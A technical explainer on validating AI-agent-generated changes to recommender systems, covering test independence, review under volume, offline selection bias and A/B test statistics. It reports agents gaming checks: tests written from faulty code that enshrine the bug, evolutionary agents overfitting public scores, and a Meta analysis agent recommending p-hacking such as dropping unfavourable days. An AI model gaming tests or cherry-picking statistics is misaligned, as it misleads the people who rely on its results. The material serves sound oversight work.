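Besides field names, a useful data schema records details such as each field's type, unit and normal range, the share of values that may be missing, and the latest acceptable update time. Kuaishou's model research uses a "feature contract" that lists each input's name, size and embedding table, which stores a learned list of numbers for each possible value. If a new design keeps the contract, it can start from the live model's weights and train only the parts it adds. A size check alone would miss an edit that pointed the "video" input at the "author" table if both tables held lists of the same length. The model would still run, but it would use numbers learned for authors instead of videos.

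**Agreement between training and serving features.** Many systems compute a feature twice, once from logs for training and once for live requests. The two programs can disagree. For example, the training code might count a user's views up to midnight while the live code counts them up to the present minute. To test for this, a team can record the features that the live system used for a sample of requests, recompute them with the training code and measure the mismatch rate,

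$$\frac{\text{values that differ by more than a set tolerance}}{\text{values compared}}.$$

An edit that raises this rate for one feature has probably changed one program but not the other. Zinkevich's guide also recommends saving the features used in live requests and training on those. This guards against a subtler mistake too, which is training on information from after the decision. For example, a video's end-of-day share count seems to predict very well whether people will share it, but that count isn't available when the ranker runs in the morning.

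**Invariance tests** change something that shouldn't matter and check that the output stays the same. If the ranker scores each video separately, shuffling the list of candidates should leave every score unchanged. A sepsis model whose code converts Fahrenheit to Celsius should give the same score for the same temperature in either unit. Related tests check the direction of a change. In the algebra tutor, the mastery estimate after a correct answer should be at least as high as it would have been after an error at the same point. Some reasonable-sounding rules are false, though. A test that required the estimate to fall after every error would reject correct code, because the Bayesian model allows for learning between attempts, so the estimate can rise even after an error.

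Meta's agent runs type checks and unit tests, builds the software and trains the model briefly before it submits the full training job. A short run can reveal crashes, invalid numbers, a loss that never falls and new parts of the network that don't learn. It can also show whether the serving system can load the finished model.

Before it writes the code, Kuaishou's agent specifies what a working change should look like in the training logs. For a gate like the one that stayed shut in Kuaishou's earlier test, it might specify an activation above 0.5 after 1,000 training steps. The system later checks whether the code matches the plan and whether it records each measurement. If the code fails, the agent has three attempts to fix it before the system abandons the round. Kuaishou uses the measurements to judge full training runs, but a run of 1,000 steps would be long enough to check this gate.

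A run can fail because of an infrastructure fault even when the code is correct. Kuaishou's system sorts failures by cause, drops runs with invalid gradients or conflicting feature tables, and retries once after a temporary infrastructure fault. This avoids wasting computing time on broken code without discarding a good change because of one temporary fault.

### When the agent writes its own tests

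Many agents write code and its tests in the same session. If the agent has misunderstood the request, its tests may contain the same misunderstanding. For example, if it adds the sharing bonus twice and then reads its own code to work out what to test, it may write a test that expects 0.2, which the faulty code will pass.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou (2026) found that, across a range of programming tasks, tests a language model wrote after seeing faulty code had a fault-detection rate of only 14%, significantly lower than that of tests written independently. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives a Java example in which the faulty code compared a piece of text with an object of another type, so the comparison was false even when both held the same characters. The model treated this as the intended behaviour and wrote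 a test that required it.

Test coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, gives little warning of the problem, though many teams set a minimum for it. The same study found that higher coverage was associated with better bug detection when the model wrote its tests from correct code, but was a poor predictor of whether the tests would find the fault when the model worked from faulty code. For example, the test that expects a bonus of 0.2 runs every line of the reward code but doesn't detect the fault.

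The agent's own tests can detect crashes and protect behaviour that already works, and tests written from faulty code sometimes expose the fault. But these tests shouldn't be the only evidence that a new change is correct. It is better to have a separate session that can't see the implementation write the important tests from the request, before the code exists. An engineer can supply a few expected values by hand, such as the 0.1 bonus. Two sessions of the same model still aren't fully independent, because an ambiguous request may mislead both in the same way.

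A team can also test its checks by planting faults in the code. For example, an engineer deletes the line that registers a scoring rule, turns a switch on by default or misspells a field name, and then runs the checks. If they all pass, they would probably miss the same fault in an agent's patch.

### Human review under volume

Engineers usually propose a change as a pull request, which a colleague reads before it joins the main code. This check depends on the colleague having time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. AI-authored pull requests grew to about 90% of the total. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled.

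At this company, AI-authored requests were larger than others (a median of 66 changed lines against 41) but merged at the same rate. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge. But the company handled the extra volume mainly by letting changes bypass human review, and automated review replaced part of what people had done.

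The share of requests that reversed an earlier change stayed stable, which suggests that quality did not fall sharply. This evidence is less reassuring for a recommender than for most software, because engineers reverse a change when they notice a problem, and a ranker that reads a meaningless field may show no obvious sign of one.

Other studies find less review where agents do more of the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after adjusting for how much each contributor submitted. For "fleet operators", the contributors with the strongest signs of automation, the rate was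 below 30%.

Agents account for only part of that last figure. The same contributors had a review rate of only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic coding tools came into use, so they already worked with less oversight than others. Among repositories that stayed active throughout, their rate fell to 40%. That 10-point drop is a better estimate of the change than the 50-point gap between fleet operators and everyone else.

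*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests written by a person with AI help closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors who did not own the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for human-only work and of what one would expect. Maintainers can read a change without leaving a formal review, so the share of changes that went unread is probably lower than the share with no formal review.

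*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) combined a survey with interviews of 24 developers who review a lot of code, and found that the volume can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Developers said AI reviewers improved quality and speed, but those who used them did not report less difficulty keeping up. This may be because the developers with the most to review are also the most likely to use them.

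Human review can limit an agent's output, as Meta found with RACER, an agent that finds and cleans up messy code. *Autonomous Refactoring for Perfective Maintenance at Scale* (Mockus, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a "wall of diffs", meaning more proposed changes than reviewers can handle. Meta responded by screening changes automatically before people see them, giving engineers credit for reviewing, and considering each reviewer's queue when assigning work.

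Of the changes that RACER started and engineers accepted, 35% had no human edits. Engineers spent 4% as much time on each of these as on an ordinary manual change. They may have spent so little time because the code was good enough to approve quickly, or because they barely read it. Mockus and colleagues measured effort rather than defects, so their results don't show which. They found that files needed slightly less work after RACER tidied them than after people did, but RACER may have chosen easier files.

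Refactoring is unusually easy to check because it should not change the program's behaviour, so reviewers can test the new version against the old one. A new reward definition has no such reference for correct behaviour, so it needs more than a quick look.

Some companies have abandoned human review. According to *Level Up!*, StrongDM's instructions to its coding agents forbid people to review the code. This is arguably reasonable where automated tests can fully describe the correct behaviour, since a tired reviewer may add little. People are also poor at spotting plausible field names that don't exist, which a schema lookup catches instantly.

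When an edit changes what a decision system aims for, no schema or test can determine whether the new aim is right, such as whether a platform should reward sharing or a tutor should accept a lower level of mastery. Reviewers need time for those questions, so it makes sense to have programs check names, registrations and switches, and to send reviewers a short edit with the intended change in behaviour and a few before-and-after examples.

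## Choosing changes on past data

Traffic for live tests is limited, so teams use logs of past user behavior to score the changes that pass the code checks and choose which ones to test. Agents make this step harder because they produce many candidates. Some will score well by luck, and others because the score differs from the real goal.

### One optimisation inside another

Wang and colleagues treat the work at YouTube as two nested searches, as described earlier. The inner one is ordinary training, which fits the model weights $\theta$ to the logged data $\mathcal{D}$ for a given configuration $\Phi$:

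$$\theta^*(\Phi) = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{proxy}}(\mathcal{D};\theta,\Phi).$$

The outer one looks for the configuration whose trained model does best on the online metrics $M$ within the cost limit.

Training takes only hours because the optimizer can use the loss to work out which way to move each weight. Online metrics don't provide that direction, and they arrive slowly. But the loss is only a proxy, so a model can get better at predicting a poorly defined reward while users become less satisfied.

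*Self-EvolveRec* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses the same nested form for its own agent, but its $M$ is a score on held-out past data. The outer problem therefore takes far fewer resources to work on. Solving it finds the best configuration for the old logs, but we don't know whether that configuration is also best for users. YouTube uses offline scores only to help decide which candidates get a live test.

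### When losses stop being comparable

As the sharing edit showed, two losses measure different things once the reward has changed, and the lower one may only reflect an easier task. Wang and colleagues point out that a model trained on clicks alone will have a lower loss than one trained on clicks and satisfaction. In the extreme case, if the reward gave every video the same value, the model could reach a loss of zero without learning anything about which video to show.

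YouTube's agent avoids this by evaluating new rewards on a separate metric whose definition stays fixed, such as how closely the model's scores track long watches. Correlation with retention or repeat viewing can serve the same purpose, though all of these are still proxies. A reward based only on long watches would probably score well on the long-watch measure even if it gave little weight to short videos that people value. It helps to include at least one measure that the new reward doesn't contain.

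Huang, Feng and Wu (2026), in *Try Before You Evolve*, found the same problem on public data with agents that rewrite the training code of small recommenders. In one round on Amazon office products, they trained three candidate edits for 15% of the usual number of steps. One edit replaced the loss function and reached a loss of 6.2, while the other two reached about 1.05. Only the edit with the highest loss ranked products better than the current version.

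A loss can mislead even when nobody changes it. The starting model in that experiment learned by comparing the item a user chose with one random alternative. It got only 6.4% of these comparisons wrong, so its loss was close to the minimum. But when Huang and colleagues compared the chosen item with 32 random ones, at least one of them scored higher in 55% of cases, and the full catalogue had 77,551 items. They judge edits by NDCG@10 instead, which depends on the chosen item's rank $r$ in the whole catalogue:

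$$\text{NDCG@10} = \begin{cases} 1/\log_2(r+1) & \text{if } r \le 10 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

When each user has one correct item, the user's score is 1 if that item is ranked first, 0.5 if it is third and 0 if it is eleventh. The final score is the average over users.

### The best of 100 changes that do nothing

Every offline score contains noise. Two training runs of the same code differ because of random starting weights and data order. The validation set (past data kept out of training to compare candidates) also covers just a sample of users.

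Suppose an agent tries $N$ changes that have no effect, and the noise in each score is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of them will still appear to beat the baseline, on average by this much:

| Changes tried | Apparent gain of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5σ |
| 100 | 2.5σ |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ |

A gain of 2.5σ would be convincing if only one change had been tested, because noise alone produces a gain that large less than once in 100 tries. But the best of 100 changes typically shows a gain of that size even if none of them is an improvement.

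Most batches contain some useful changes, and the best-looking one is then a reasonable choice, but its score exaggerates its value. Suppose the true effects on AUC vary around zero with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 0.0005, and $\sigma$ is 0.001. The best of 100 will show a gain of about $2.5\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2} = 0.0028$. The share of this that is real, on average, is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2} = 0.2,$$

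or about 0.0006. A team that reports 0.0028 overstates the gain fivefold.

The problem gets worse when each edit builds on the last and all are scored on the same validation set. Suppose an agent makes 100 successive edits with no real effect. Each shifts the score by a random amount, with standard deviation $s$, depending on whether it happens to suit the users in that set. The agent keeps the 50 or so edits that raise the score, by about $0.8s$ each, and ends with an apparent gain of about $40s$. Real shifts seldom simply add together, but each kept edit does fit the system a little more closely to the validation users. An agent that reads its past scores before planning the next edit can also learn those users' quirks from rejected edits.

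*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) measured this kind of overfitting outside recommenders. The study covers 121 runs of agents that repeatedly edit programs and build on the high-scoring ones. On programming-contest problems, the agents could see a public score, and the researchers later ran the contest's private tests. Two of the four agent systems overfit on at least 30% of the problems tested. On one problem, one system's rating on the private tests rose by 1,606 points, while another's fell by 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

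Four remedies help, and they deal with different parts of the problem.

- Repeated seeds reduce the noise from training. Averaging four runs with different random seeds halves it. To save computing time, a team can rerun only the few best candidates and judge them on the new runs alone, since luck helped select the first scores. New seeds don't help with the validation users, who stay the same.

- A sealed final test set deals with those users. Huang and colleagues let the agent compare candidates on one group of users and use a separate group to decide whether an edit replaces the current version. The agent learns only the decision, not the second group's scores. Each user's latest interaction stays sealed until the search is over. Once someone has looked at the sealed result and changed the system in response, the team needs a new set, which later days of logs can supply.

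- The team should rerun the baseline alongside each batch, on the same data. A stored baseline score may have been lucky, in which case good changes fail to beat it, or unlucky, in which case useless ones pass. It also becomes outdated when users' behaviour changes.

- The number of tries needs a limit, set in advance. Cutting the tries from 1,000 to 100 lowers the best lucky score only from 3.2σ to 2.5σ, so the main benefit is that the team knows how high to set the bar. To keep the chance that any of 100 useless changes passes below 5%, a gain must exceed about 3.3σ.

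*EvoRec* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Alibaba that stops after 50 rounds or after several consecutive rounds without improvement. It can also stop when it reaches a target score, which is a riskier rule because one lucky result can end the search.

### A better score from an inactive gate

The gate that stayed shut in Kuaishou's test still raised AUC by 0.0003, which means the model ranked the positive example above the negative one in three more of every 10,000 pairs.

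The published design multiplies an input $x$ by $\tanh(V_0x)$, where $V_0$ is a set of learned weights and $\tanh$ squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. If the starting weights are so small that $V_0x$ is 0.01 when $x$ is 2, for example, the output is about 0.02. The one-line fix, which raised the gain to 0.0022, changes the formula to

$$x\,(1+\tanh(V_0x)),$$

which gives 2.02 for the same numbers. The input now passes almost unchanged at first, and the gate can learn to strengthen or weaken it.

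The log readings that the agent specifies before each run are part of an explanation of why the change should help, set out as a chain of causes. After the run, the agent marks each link in the chain as verified, broken or unclear. An ordinary program accepts the explanation only if the agent has marked every link as verified. *AgentX* treats a higher AUC without an accepted explanation as a reason to stop, so the agent did not record the 0.0003 increase as a success.

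A lesson must then pass two more checks before it can guide future rounds. It needs evidence from at least two independent runs, and a separate agent tries to refute the claimed mechanism. If the dispute is unresolved, the lesson goes forward with a warning.

This procedure can catch errors that repeated seeds would miss. Some side effect of the new code might have produced the 0.0003 improvement with every seed, and the agent would have wrongly concluded that such gates help slightly. The agent also learned from the logs what to fix, which it could not have learned from a score alone.

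This rule requires extra logging and extra model calls. It also delays or rejects the many useful machine-learning changes that work for reasons nobody has established. Even a verified chain does not prove the cause. An activation above 0.5 shows that a gate is open, but a gate stuck open would give the same reading. Retraining with the gate fixed open would be a stronger test, but it would take another run. It makes sense to require a verified mechanism before an agent stores a lesson that will influence later work. For a single change, a large gain that repeats across seeds is enough to justify a live test.

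Some of Kuaishou's other results also need such a check. Its agent reproduced published designs on four public datasets. Two of the designs, HiSAC and LASER, each matched the baseline's AUC to four decimal places on three of the four. Retraining an unchanged model with a new seed would often change the fourth decimal, so the added parts were probably inactive on those datasets. Kuaishou's report still presents all the reproductions as evidence that the agent reproduces papers faithfully.

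### From 214 experiments to two launches

Kuaishou also ran a study of new model designs, separate from the three-week deployment described earlier. The agent reproduced 113 recent papers on recommendation, picked the best designs and added parts from other papers. It submitted 214 of these combinations for training.

| Stage | Experiments | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatched | 214 | |
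| Completed | 180 | 84.1% |
| Beat a simplified baseline offline | 104 | 57.8% |
| Tested online | 22 | 21.2% |
| Positive online | 5 | 22.7% |
| Launchable | 2 | 40.0% |

The two launchable models raised live-streaming watch time by 0.865%. The 104 offline successes are less impressive than they look, because the baseline was a production model that the team had to simplify to fit public datasets, which lack many of Kuaishou's features. *AgentX* calls beating this baseline necessary but not sufficient for business value. It may not be necessary, since a design could fail on public data and still do well with the richer features.

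Of the 22 designs that reached a live test, 17 did not produce a positive result, even though they had passed the offline comparison and a further selection. An offline win is therefore weak evidence of an online one. We can't tell how much the offline stage helped, because the agent never tested the losing designs live. If they would have succeeded at the same 23% rate, the offline scores were useless for choosing designs. A team could find out by occasionally including a few lower-ranked but apparently harmless candidates in its live tests.

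A change can improve results in one offline test and worsen them in another. RankUp, a published design meant to keep a model's internal representations diverse, raised AUC on three of the four public datasets. In Kuaishou's production setting, it lowered AUC by 0.0203, and the training logs were inconsistent with its central claim. The agent then excluded every part of RankUp from further experiments. Other designs transferred better. When the team tested seven combinations on a large advertising dataset, the one that had performed best on public data also ranked first there, although its gain fell from an average of 0.0258 to 0.0151.

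Mu and colleagues report that an offline improvement carried over to live use, but for only one model. After 50 rounds on logs from a Southeast Asian shopping platform, the agent's model beat its starting version by 4.39% on one offline measure. In a seven-day A/B test, advertising revenue was then 1.85% higher and the click rate 1.02% higher. Because only the finished model went live, the test can't show which of the agent's changes helped. The offline results also contain an error. The industrial table gives a higher recall for the first five recommendations than for the first ten, which is impossible when each user has one correct item, so some of the table's labels must be wrong.

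### Estimating a live result from old logs

Logs contain users' reactions only to what the old ranker showed them. Inverse-propensity estimation can correct for this if the old ranker chose partly at random and logged its probabilities. It gives more weight to choices that the new ranker would make more often:

$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i.$$

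Here $x_i$ is the situation, $a_i$ the video shown and $r_i$ the result, such as 1 for a long watch and 0 otherwise. Each $\pi$ is the probability that a ranker shows that video, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the propensity.

Suppose there are only two videos and 1,000 logged requests.

| Video | Old probability | Times shown | Long watches | New probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 800 | 400 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
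| B | 0.2 | 200 | 140 | 0.8 | 4 |

The old ranker's rate of long watches was 540 out of 1,000, or 0.54. The estimate for the new one is

$$\frac{400 \times 0.25 + 140 \times 4}{1000} = 0.66.$$

The method fails if the old ranker never showed a video that the new one would show, because the logs contain no reactions to reweight. Many rankers sort by score and have this problem for most videos. A team can fix it by showing a small share of users partly random choices, but those users may get worse recommendations.

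Rare choices make the estimate unstable. If the old ranker had shown B only 1% of the time, each view of B would have a weight of 80, and one extra long watch would raise the estimate by 0.08. Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but biased. Whole lists are harder to evaluate, because ten videos have more than 3.6 million possible orders and the logs will contain very few of them. An agent that searches for the highest estimate will tend to find rankers whose estimates are high by chance because of a few heavily weighted views, so the remedies for noisy selection also apply.

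The formula also cannot predict how a new ranker would change users' habits, such as whether they come back next month, because it reweights requests they made under the old ranker.

### Simulated users and short trials

*Self-EvolveRec* uses a language model to simulate users. Each simulated user has a real person's history and a persona rated low, medium or high on activity, conformity and taste for variety. For each one, the model generates a critique of a list of recommendations, for example that the user wants cheap accessories but keeps getting expensive electronics. Another step summarises the complaints that many simulated users share.

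A diagnosis program then checks the recommender for internal faults, such as learned item representations that have become nearly identical. The agent updates this program as the recommender changes. If simulated users complain of boredom, the agent can add a metric for how varied the top items are.

The agent uses the complaints to plan its next edit, and a standard score on held-out interactions measures the result. This is sensible because a language model's opinion of a list can sound convincing without matching what people would do. Before using complaints to choose between edits, the team would have to compare them with real users' reactions.

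Huang and colleagues re-implemented Kim and colleagues' agent and two others that lack this feedback. The agent with feedback improved the recommender in 15 of 30 full training runs, compared with 11 of 30 for each of the others. This modestly supports diagnosing faults before proposing edits, but it doesn't show how much the simulated users contributed.

The paper's own method asks a language model for three edits per round and gives each a short trial. Each trial starts from the same weights as the full run, covers the first 4,000 of up to 26,000 training steps, and ends with an NDCG@10 score. Only the highest-scoring edit gets a full run. With this screening, 23 of 30 full runs improved the recommender. On a dataset of CD purchases, with a limit of one GPU hour including trials, the method scored 8.7% higher than the best of the three other agents.

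They then kept everything else the same and changed how the agent chose among the three edits.

| Way of choosing | NDCG@10, CDs | NDCG@10, office products | Worst drop after a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.0470 | 0.0119 | 48.9% |
| A language model reads the code | 0.0608 | 0.0204 | 83.1% |
| Brief further training of the current model | 0.0588 | 0.0200 | 21.7% |
| Short trial from the start | 0.0594 | 0.0242 | 5.3% |

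The language-model judge did slightly but not significantly better than the trials on CDs. It also chose an edit that removed most of the recommender's accuracy. In a later check on edits with known results, the judge was worse than chance at separating good edits from bad ones (AUC 0.36), while short trials reached 0.71. Both methods picked the best edit in only three of seven groups, compared with about two expected by chance. Short trials seem better at rejecting bad edits than at finding the best one.

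The unchanged version gets a trial too, and 38 of the 58 edits proposed on the two shopping datasets failed to beat it. When the chosen edit beat the unchanged version, 11 of 13 full runs led to an improvement, compared with two of seven when it didn't. A team could therefore skip the full run when no edit beats the unchanged version, though it would occasionally miss a small gain.

These results come from public datasets and one language model, with no live users. Each setting had only one search, and any gain above 0.0001 counted as an improvement, so some of the 23 successes may be due to luck. The significance tests resample users but do not repeat the search. Short trials also favour changes that help early in training over those that help later, such as a lower learning rate.

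### What the agents change

A rising score can come from a new idea or from better settings for an old one. Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model label every edit in their 121 runs on mathematics and programming tasks. Tuning numerical settings was the most common type of edit. Using an outside library, making the code more efficient and changing its architecture were rarer but the most likely to raise the score. The library result is the least certain, because the model's labels for that type agreed poorly with people's. The runs also tended to stall, and much of the search went into edits that contributed nothing to the final program.

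About 30% of the lines the agents added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the run. Huang and colleagues saw similar repetition in agents working on recommenders. On a music dataset, one agent spent a whole search raising the number of random alternatives used in training from 8 to 1,024. In three consecutive rounds, another agent proposed the same way of cropping users' histories and got the same result again.

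The agent may notice such repeats in YouTube's journal of past experiments, but a program can catch exact ones more reliably. Huang and colleagues' system removes any edit whose code matches a version already trained. Near-copies will still get through. Each one that trains with a different seed gives the same idea another chance at a lucky score, so it should count towards the limit on tries.

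## Testing changes on live users

A good offline score can justify testing a change on live users, but only the live test can show how they respond. An A/B test assigns users to two groups at random, so the groups differ at the start only by chance. If they later differ by more than chance would explain, the change is probably the cause. Agents use the same method as engineers but run many more tests, so teams need stricter rules for deciding which apparent improvements to trust.

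### Assigning users without collisions

A test platform typically hashes each user's identifier into a bucket number, so the same person gets the same version on every visit. According to *AgentX*, Kuaishou uses the account number for changes tied to an account and the device number for changes to how the app works on a device. When a test covers both logged-in and anonymous users, Kuaishou uses the account number if there is one and the device number otherwise. A person who logs in during such a test might switch groups, which would make the comparison slightly less accurate.

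Two experiments conflict if they change the same setting for the same users. Suppose one test sets the weight on shared videos to 0.1 and another sets it to 0.3. A user in both tests can get only one of those values, so at least one test isn't measuring what its owner intended. Experiments on the same setting therefore need separate groups of users. Experiments on unrelated settings can usually share users, because random assignment spreads the users in each experiment's groups evenly across the other's.

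Kuaishou's agent must scan for a free bucket of users at every launch rather than reuse an earlier scan. If several are free, it compares their users' past behaviour and picks groups that were already similar. Any new setting must default to the control group's value, so users outside the test are unaffected. A person has to create the experiment on the platform before the agent can fill in its settings.

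Assigning users to separate buckets doesn't fully isolate the groups. If a new ad ranker uses up an advertiser's daily budget on its own group, the old ranker has fewer ads left to show, and the comparison exaggerates the gain. *When Does Interference Matter?* (2024) examines how such interference affects the rates of false positives and missed effects on platforms with limited stock. Adding users doesn't solve the problem, because both groups still draw on the same stock.

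### Fixing the rules before the results arrive

The test plan should specify the main metric, the smallest gain worth having, the guardrail limits, the statistical method and the duration. Kuaishou's evaluation agent then returns one of three verdicts. For a "keep", the change must raise the main metric by a minimum, statistically significant amount without unacceptable damage to the guardrail metrics. "Extend" gives an inconclusive test more time, up to a maximum number of days. "Discard" ends the test. The agent bases its verdict on complete days of data and uses real-time readings only to detect breakage.

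The language model should not do the statistics itself. *Fisher-R1* (2026) reports that current agents can make subtle inference errors even on well-defined hypothesis tests. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta's staff read and diagnose experiments. The model chooses which analyses to run, and ordinary code computes every number. A program blocks any report that has an empty section or a figure it can't trace to its source. When Meta let the same agent draft answers in a question-and-answer forum, where no such check applied, the share of answers that another model judged correct dropped noticeably.

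*Verify, Don't Trust* (2026), an account of agent-run experiments on video retrieval, sets a similar standard. A completed run counts as evidence only if a person approves the intended comparisons beforehand, code checks the resulting quantities, and a person then decides to admit the result.

An agent can do the arithmetic correctly and still mislead by choosing the wrong thing to compute. In a number of sessions, Meta's agent recommended p-hacking, which means searching the data until something looks significant. For example, it suggested removing days with unfavourable readings. Some users asked for this outright. One asked whether the new version was significantly better in any seven-day period, and another asked for valid reasons to justify removing a date. A four-week test contains 22 seven-day periods, and each one is another opportunity for a significant result to appear by chance.

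Sometimes a team should exclude a day from the data. The same agent took ten minutes to discover that a metric counted events twice on days when experiment versions rotated, an investigation that would otherwise have stayed open for a day. The reason for excluding a day should be a documented fault, and the team should exclude it for both groups, however that changes the result. Daley and colleagues would let engineers and agents look anywhere while debugging, but would base a launch decision on the metrics, criteria and duration that the team fixed before the test. Meta now audits finished sessions for requests that break this rule.

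Kuaishou's agent may shorten or shift the observation window when data is missing. This is sensible if a fixed rule determines the new window. But if the agent chooses the window after seeing the results, it could choose a favourable one without being told to.

### How many users a test needs

The usual rule of thumb for the number of users in each arm (the old version's group or the new one's) is

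$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the metric between users and $\delta$ is the effect to detect. It gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, at the usual 5% significance level. The 16 is $2(1.96+0.84)^2$, rounded up.

Watch time varies greatly between people, so suppose its standard deviation equals its mean. Detecting a gain of 0.05% of the mean then takes

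$$\frac{16}{0.0005^2} = 64 \text{ million users per arm.}$$

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many users. Kuaishou's first formula for after-watching behaviour raised watch time by 0.021%, and detecting an effect that small would take about 360 million users per arm on the same assumption. With 10,000 people per arm, a test can reliably detect only effects of at least 0.04 standard deviations. That would be a 4% change in watch time, more than twice the largest gain in viewing time reported for any of the agents described earlier. Classroom trials often have fewer than 10,000 people per arm.

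CUPED (controlled-experiment using pre-experiment data) reduces the number of users needed. Much of the variation in a test existed before it began, because some people always watch for hours and others for minutes. Let $Y$ be a user's watch time during the test and $X$ the same user's watch time beforehand. CUPED replaces $Y$ with

$$Y^* = Y - \theta\,(X-\bar{X}), \qquad \theta = \frac{\text{Cov}(X,Y)}{\text{Var}(X)}.$$

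If $\theta$ is 0.8, for example, the method subtracts 16 minutes from someone who used to watch 20 minutes a day more than average. The change can't have affected $X$, which came first, so the subtraction removes differences between people without removing the effect of the change. The remaining variance is

$$\text{Var}(Y^*) = \text{Var}(Y)\,(1-\rho^2),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between $X$ and $Y$. A correlation of 0.7 leaves 51% of the variance and cuts the 64 million users to about 33 million. A correlation of 0.3 leaves 91%, which hardly helps. New users have no history, so the method does nothing for them.

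When the data doesn't suit CUPED, Kuaishou's agent falls back on a plain comparison of the groups or on difference-in-differences, which subtracts each user's full earlier value (equivalent to $\theta = 1$). If watch time has the same variance before and during the test, the adjusted variance is $2(1-\rho)\,\text{Var}(Y)$. This is 60% of the original variance at a correlation of 0.7, but 140% at a correlation of 0.3, which is worse than no adjustment. The plan should therefore specify when each method applies. An agent that tries all three and reports the most favourable result is also p-hacking.

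Running more experiments at once can also leave fewer users in each. An AgentX worker runs eight times as many experiments at once as an engineer. If those experiments all need separate users from the same pool, each gets an eighth of the traffic, and the smallest effect it can reliably detect becomes 2.8 times larger. An effect that an experiment with the full traffic would detect 80% of the time would then be detected 17% of the time.

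Simulated users would avoid this shortage. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) finds that a language model's responses can recover a change's effect on people if researchers calibrate them against human responses and certain assumptions hold. But such a test is "correct only by assumption", unlike a test on people, which is correct by design. The assumptions are hardest to justify where simulation would help most, such as for a new kind of recommendation, where there may be no comparable human results to calibrate against.

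### False winners at agent speed

Suppose an agent tests 100 changes, of which 10 are improvements and 90 have no effect. With 80% power, 8 of the 10 improvements will show a significant gain. Each of the other 90 changes has a 2.5% chance of showing one by luck, so about 2 of them will too. The table compares this with an agent that has only 2 improvements in 100 changes.

| | 10 good changes in 100 | 2 good changes in 100 |
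|---|---|---|
| Expected real winners | 8 | 1.6 |
| Expected false winners | 2.25 | 2.45 |
| Share of winners that are false | 22% | 60% |

Speed alone doesn't change these shares, because running ten times as many tests of the same quality produces ten times as many real winners and ten times as many false ones. The share of false winners rises if the extra ideas are worse, or if the extra tests leave too little traffic for each one. With 10 good changes but only 17% power, the agent would find an average of 1.7 real winners and 2.25 false ones, so more than half would be false.

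AgentX had 10 positive results in 100 tests. Luck alone can't plausibly explain all of them, since 100 useless changes would produce ten or more winners less than 0.1% of the time. If 10 of the 100 changes were good and the tests had 80% power, a team should expect about 10 winners, about 2 of them false. The number of false winners hardly depends on the power, because even 100 useless changes would produce only two or three. Any false winners are most likely to be on the main feed, where 8 of 95 tests succeeded, compared with 2 of 5 in life services.

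The real number at Kuaishou could be lower than two because of the minimum-effect rule, or higher because of repeated checks on extended tests. The calculation also treats every change as either useful or useless, but some of the 100 were probably harmful and even less likely to win than useless ones.

**False-discovery control** limits the expected share of winners that are false. The most common version, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, ranks the tests by p-value, which here is the chance that a useless change would look at least this good. To keep the expected share of false winners below 10%, it finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most

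$$\frac{k}{100} \times 0.10,$$

and accepts the first $k$ changes. If it accepts seven, the seventh needs a p-value of 0.007 or less instead of 0.025. In the example with 10 good changes, about 6 real winners and 0.6 false ones would pass. Because an agent's tests finish one at a time, a team would need an online version of the procedure, which sets the threshold for each test as it ends.

A stricter approach, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests to limit the chance of even one false winner. It would find only two or three of the 10 good changes. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) defends strict control for experiments where each false positive causes a specific and consequential error. It notes that when about 70% of the tested effects are null, more of the extra winners that false-discovery control admits are false. Strict control therefore makes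 sense for a change that could do serious damage, but for small ranking tweaks, missing most of the good ones is probably the greater loss.

Sequential tests allow for repeated looks at the data. If a change has no effect, a team that checks the results at ten evenly spaced points and stops as soon as they are significant at the 5% level will wrongly declare an effect about 19% of the time. If the team extends a test just once, with looks at the halfway point and the end, the false-positive rate is about 8%. Using a two-sided p-value threshold of about 0.029 at each look brings the rate back to 5%. *AgentX* sets a minimum and maximum duration but doesn't mention a stricter threshold for extended tests.

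Moving traffic towards the version that is ahead can have a similar effect. In *Practical Batch Bayesian Sampling Algorithms for Online Adaptive Traffic Experimentation* (2023), eBay staff report that methods that do this declared a winner among equally good versions much more often than A/B tests did. YouTube's agent uses different algorithms, but it re-ranks its candidates daily and shuts down those that fall off the shortlist, so a lucky start could help a candidate survive.

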